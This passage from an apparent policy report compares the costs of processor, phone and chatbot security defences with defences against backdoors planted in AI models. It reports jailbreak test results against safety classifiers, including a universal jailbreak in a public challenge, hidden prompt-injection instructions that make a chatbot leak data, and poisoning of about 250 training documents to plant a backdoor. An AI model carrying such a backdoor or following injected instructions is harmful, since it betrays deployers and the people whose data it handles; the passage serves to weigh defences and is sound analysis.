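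Fixes for new flaws can slow processors down again. In 2022, Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi disclosed a flaw called Retbleed and measured slowdowns of 14% with the fix for AMD processors and 39% with the fix for Intel's.

#### Defaults and switches in Linux

The developers of the Linux operating system set the default level of protection, and whoever runs a computer can change it. Most of the defences are on by default, but an administrator can turn off all the optional ones with a single setting, `mitigations=off`. The developers also leave on a feature that lets two programs share one processor core, even on processors where sharing carries some risk, so that computers don't suddenly slow down after an update.

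Users have influenced the defaults too. In late 2018, a test version of Linux applied one Spectre defence to every program, and some tasks ran at about half their normal speed. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, questioned whether the protection was worth the slowdown. The developers soon limited the defence to programs that turned it on or ran in a certain kind of sandbox. A later version stopped applying it automatically to the sandboxed programs.

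This correction was quick because users could measure the slowdown on their own machines. Accuracy lost to a backdoor defence is harder to spot, especially if the developer never publishes the original model for comparison.

Linux 6.17, released in September 2025, added controls by type of attack. David Kaplan, an engineer at AMD, designed them so that administrators wouldn't have to understand dozens of separate flaws. They decide instead which of five kinds of attack matter to them:

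- a program attacking the core of the operating system
- a program attacking another program
- a virtual machine attacking the computer that runs it
- a virtual machine attacking another virtual machine
- an attack between programs that share a processor core

A laboratory that runs only its own software might turn off several of these protections, while a cloud company that rents virtual machines to strangers needs most of them. Administrators are well placed to know who might attack their systems, so they specify this through the controls, and the Linux developers match their choices to particular defences. A model developer could similarly ask deployers who can send inputs to the model and what the model can do, then recommend a version accordingly.

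The case also supports some central control. A cloud company's customers can't change the settings on its computers, so they depend on the company to protect them from each other. If the company turned off a defence to save money, its customers would bear much of the risk, like the third parties in the deployer's case.

Developers can also remove protection that is no longer needed. In 2025 Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, agreed to drop a Spectre defence from Intel's graphics software because the operating system already provided enough protection. They expected some tasks to run up to 20% faster. A model developer who doesn't know the trigger would find it harder to show that a backdoor defence is redundant.

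### Optional secure modes

Some companies offer a stricter mode for the few people who face serious attacks, while everyone else keeps all the features. Apple introduced Lockdown Mode for iPhones, iPads and Macs in 2022, and OpenAI announced a mode with the same name for ChatGPT in February 2026.

| | Apple's Lockdown Mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Spyware made for attacks on particular people | Hidden instructions in a web page or file that make the chatbot leak private data |
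| Features lost or limited | Most types of message attachment, link previews, some web technologies, FaceTime calls from strangers | Live web browsing, and other features that could send data out |
| Intended for | People such as journalists and activists whom spyware users may target | People such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations |
| Who turns it on | The owner of the device | At launch, an organisation's administrator |

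The two modes share a name but differ in who can turn them on. A journalist can turn on Apple's mode herself if she thinks a government is spying on her. ChatGPT's mode began as an option for organisations, so an employee depended on her employer to turn it on. OpenAI said it planned to offer the mode to individual customers later.

Users can see which features they lose when they turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode, but the benefit is harder to measure. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates spyware, reported in 2023 that some targets with the mode turned on had received warnings of an attempted attack. It had not seen that attack succeed against a device in Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging, but researchers can count only the attacks they discover.

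Neither company appears to have published take-up figures. Apple expected very few people to need the mode, so low overall use would not mean it had failed. The share of high-risk people who use it would be more useful to know, but difficult to estimate because many targets don't know that anyone is spying on them.

Low take-up can create a risk for the people who do use a defence. In 2022 the software developer John Ozbay showed that a website can detect Apple's Lockdown Mode from the features that are missing, so a visitor who has it turned on stands out if few other people use it.

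Secure modes fit the idea that end users should be able to ask for more protection but not less. They work best when people know they are likely targets and can judge what they are giving up. Few end users could make that judgement about a backdoor, which supports giving the choice to deployers first.

### Safety classifiers and tiered access

AI companies use safety classifiers to stop chatbots from helping with tasks such as making chemical weapons. These detectors, which can be separate from the model or built into it, check users' requests and the model's answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. They sometimes block harmless ones too, such as a chemistry student's question about a toxic compound.

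In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested this defence on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

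A second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that reduced both refusals and extra computing. A lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity checks every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more computing. The refusal rate on real traffic was 0.05%, or about 500 refusals per million requests, compared with 3,800 extra refusals per million under the earlier system. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1%.

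As with adversarial training and processor defences, the performance loss shrank once engineers worked on it. A legal limit based on the first published figures would have been out of date within a year. Regulators who set a minimum for backdoor defences would have to review it regularly.

The developer has a stronger reason to keep control of the classifier than of a backdoor defence. A person who wants to make a weapon would turn the classifier off, and the harm would fall on strangers. A deployer with a backdoored model is more often a victim and usually wants the defence to work, so letting the deployer set the trade-off is less dangerous.

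Developers can still apply different restrictions to different users. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model as critical, the highest level in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen some safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

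Tiered access reduces the burden on users the company trusts, but the company decides whom to trust. A small firm that defends hospitals against hackers may need the same tools as an attacker but not be among the first to get them. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to grant access, so outside checks on its decisions would be useful.

### Where the comparison with backdoors fails

People can often test these other defences by attacking them. Anyone with a robust image classifier's weights can search for adversarial examples and count how many succeed. Researchers can run a Spectre attack on the same computer before and after a fix. Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in February 2025, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, and one of those four used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level.

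In each of these tests, the tester can tell whether the attack has worked, but a developer can't check for a backdoor this way without knowing its trigger. A public leaderboard could therefore rank backdoor defences only on triggers planted for the test.

The difference is smaller for some of the defences. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it, as happened with TRADES. The evidence for secure modes consists largely of the attacks researchers happen to have found. A company that offers a secure mode has to estimate its benefit much as a developer does after removing a suspected backdoor.

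Differential privacy comes with a proof that covers attacks nobody has thought of. It even limits how much one poisoned training example can affect a model. But the exponent grows with the number of examples. For VaultGemma, an attacker who put poison into 250 separate sequences, about the number of documents that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments, would face a limit of

e^(250 × 2) = e^500 ≈ 10^217

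A limit this large rules out nothing. To keep the combined ε for 250 sequences at 2, the developer would need an ε of 0.008 for each. The extra noise would probably make the model far less useful than even VaultGemma.
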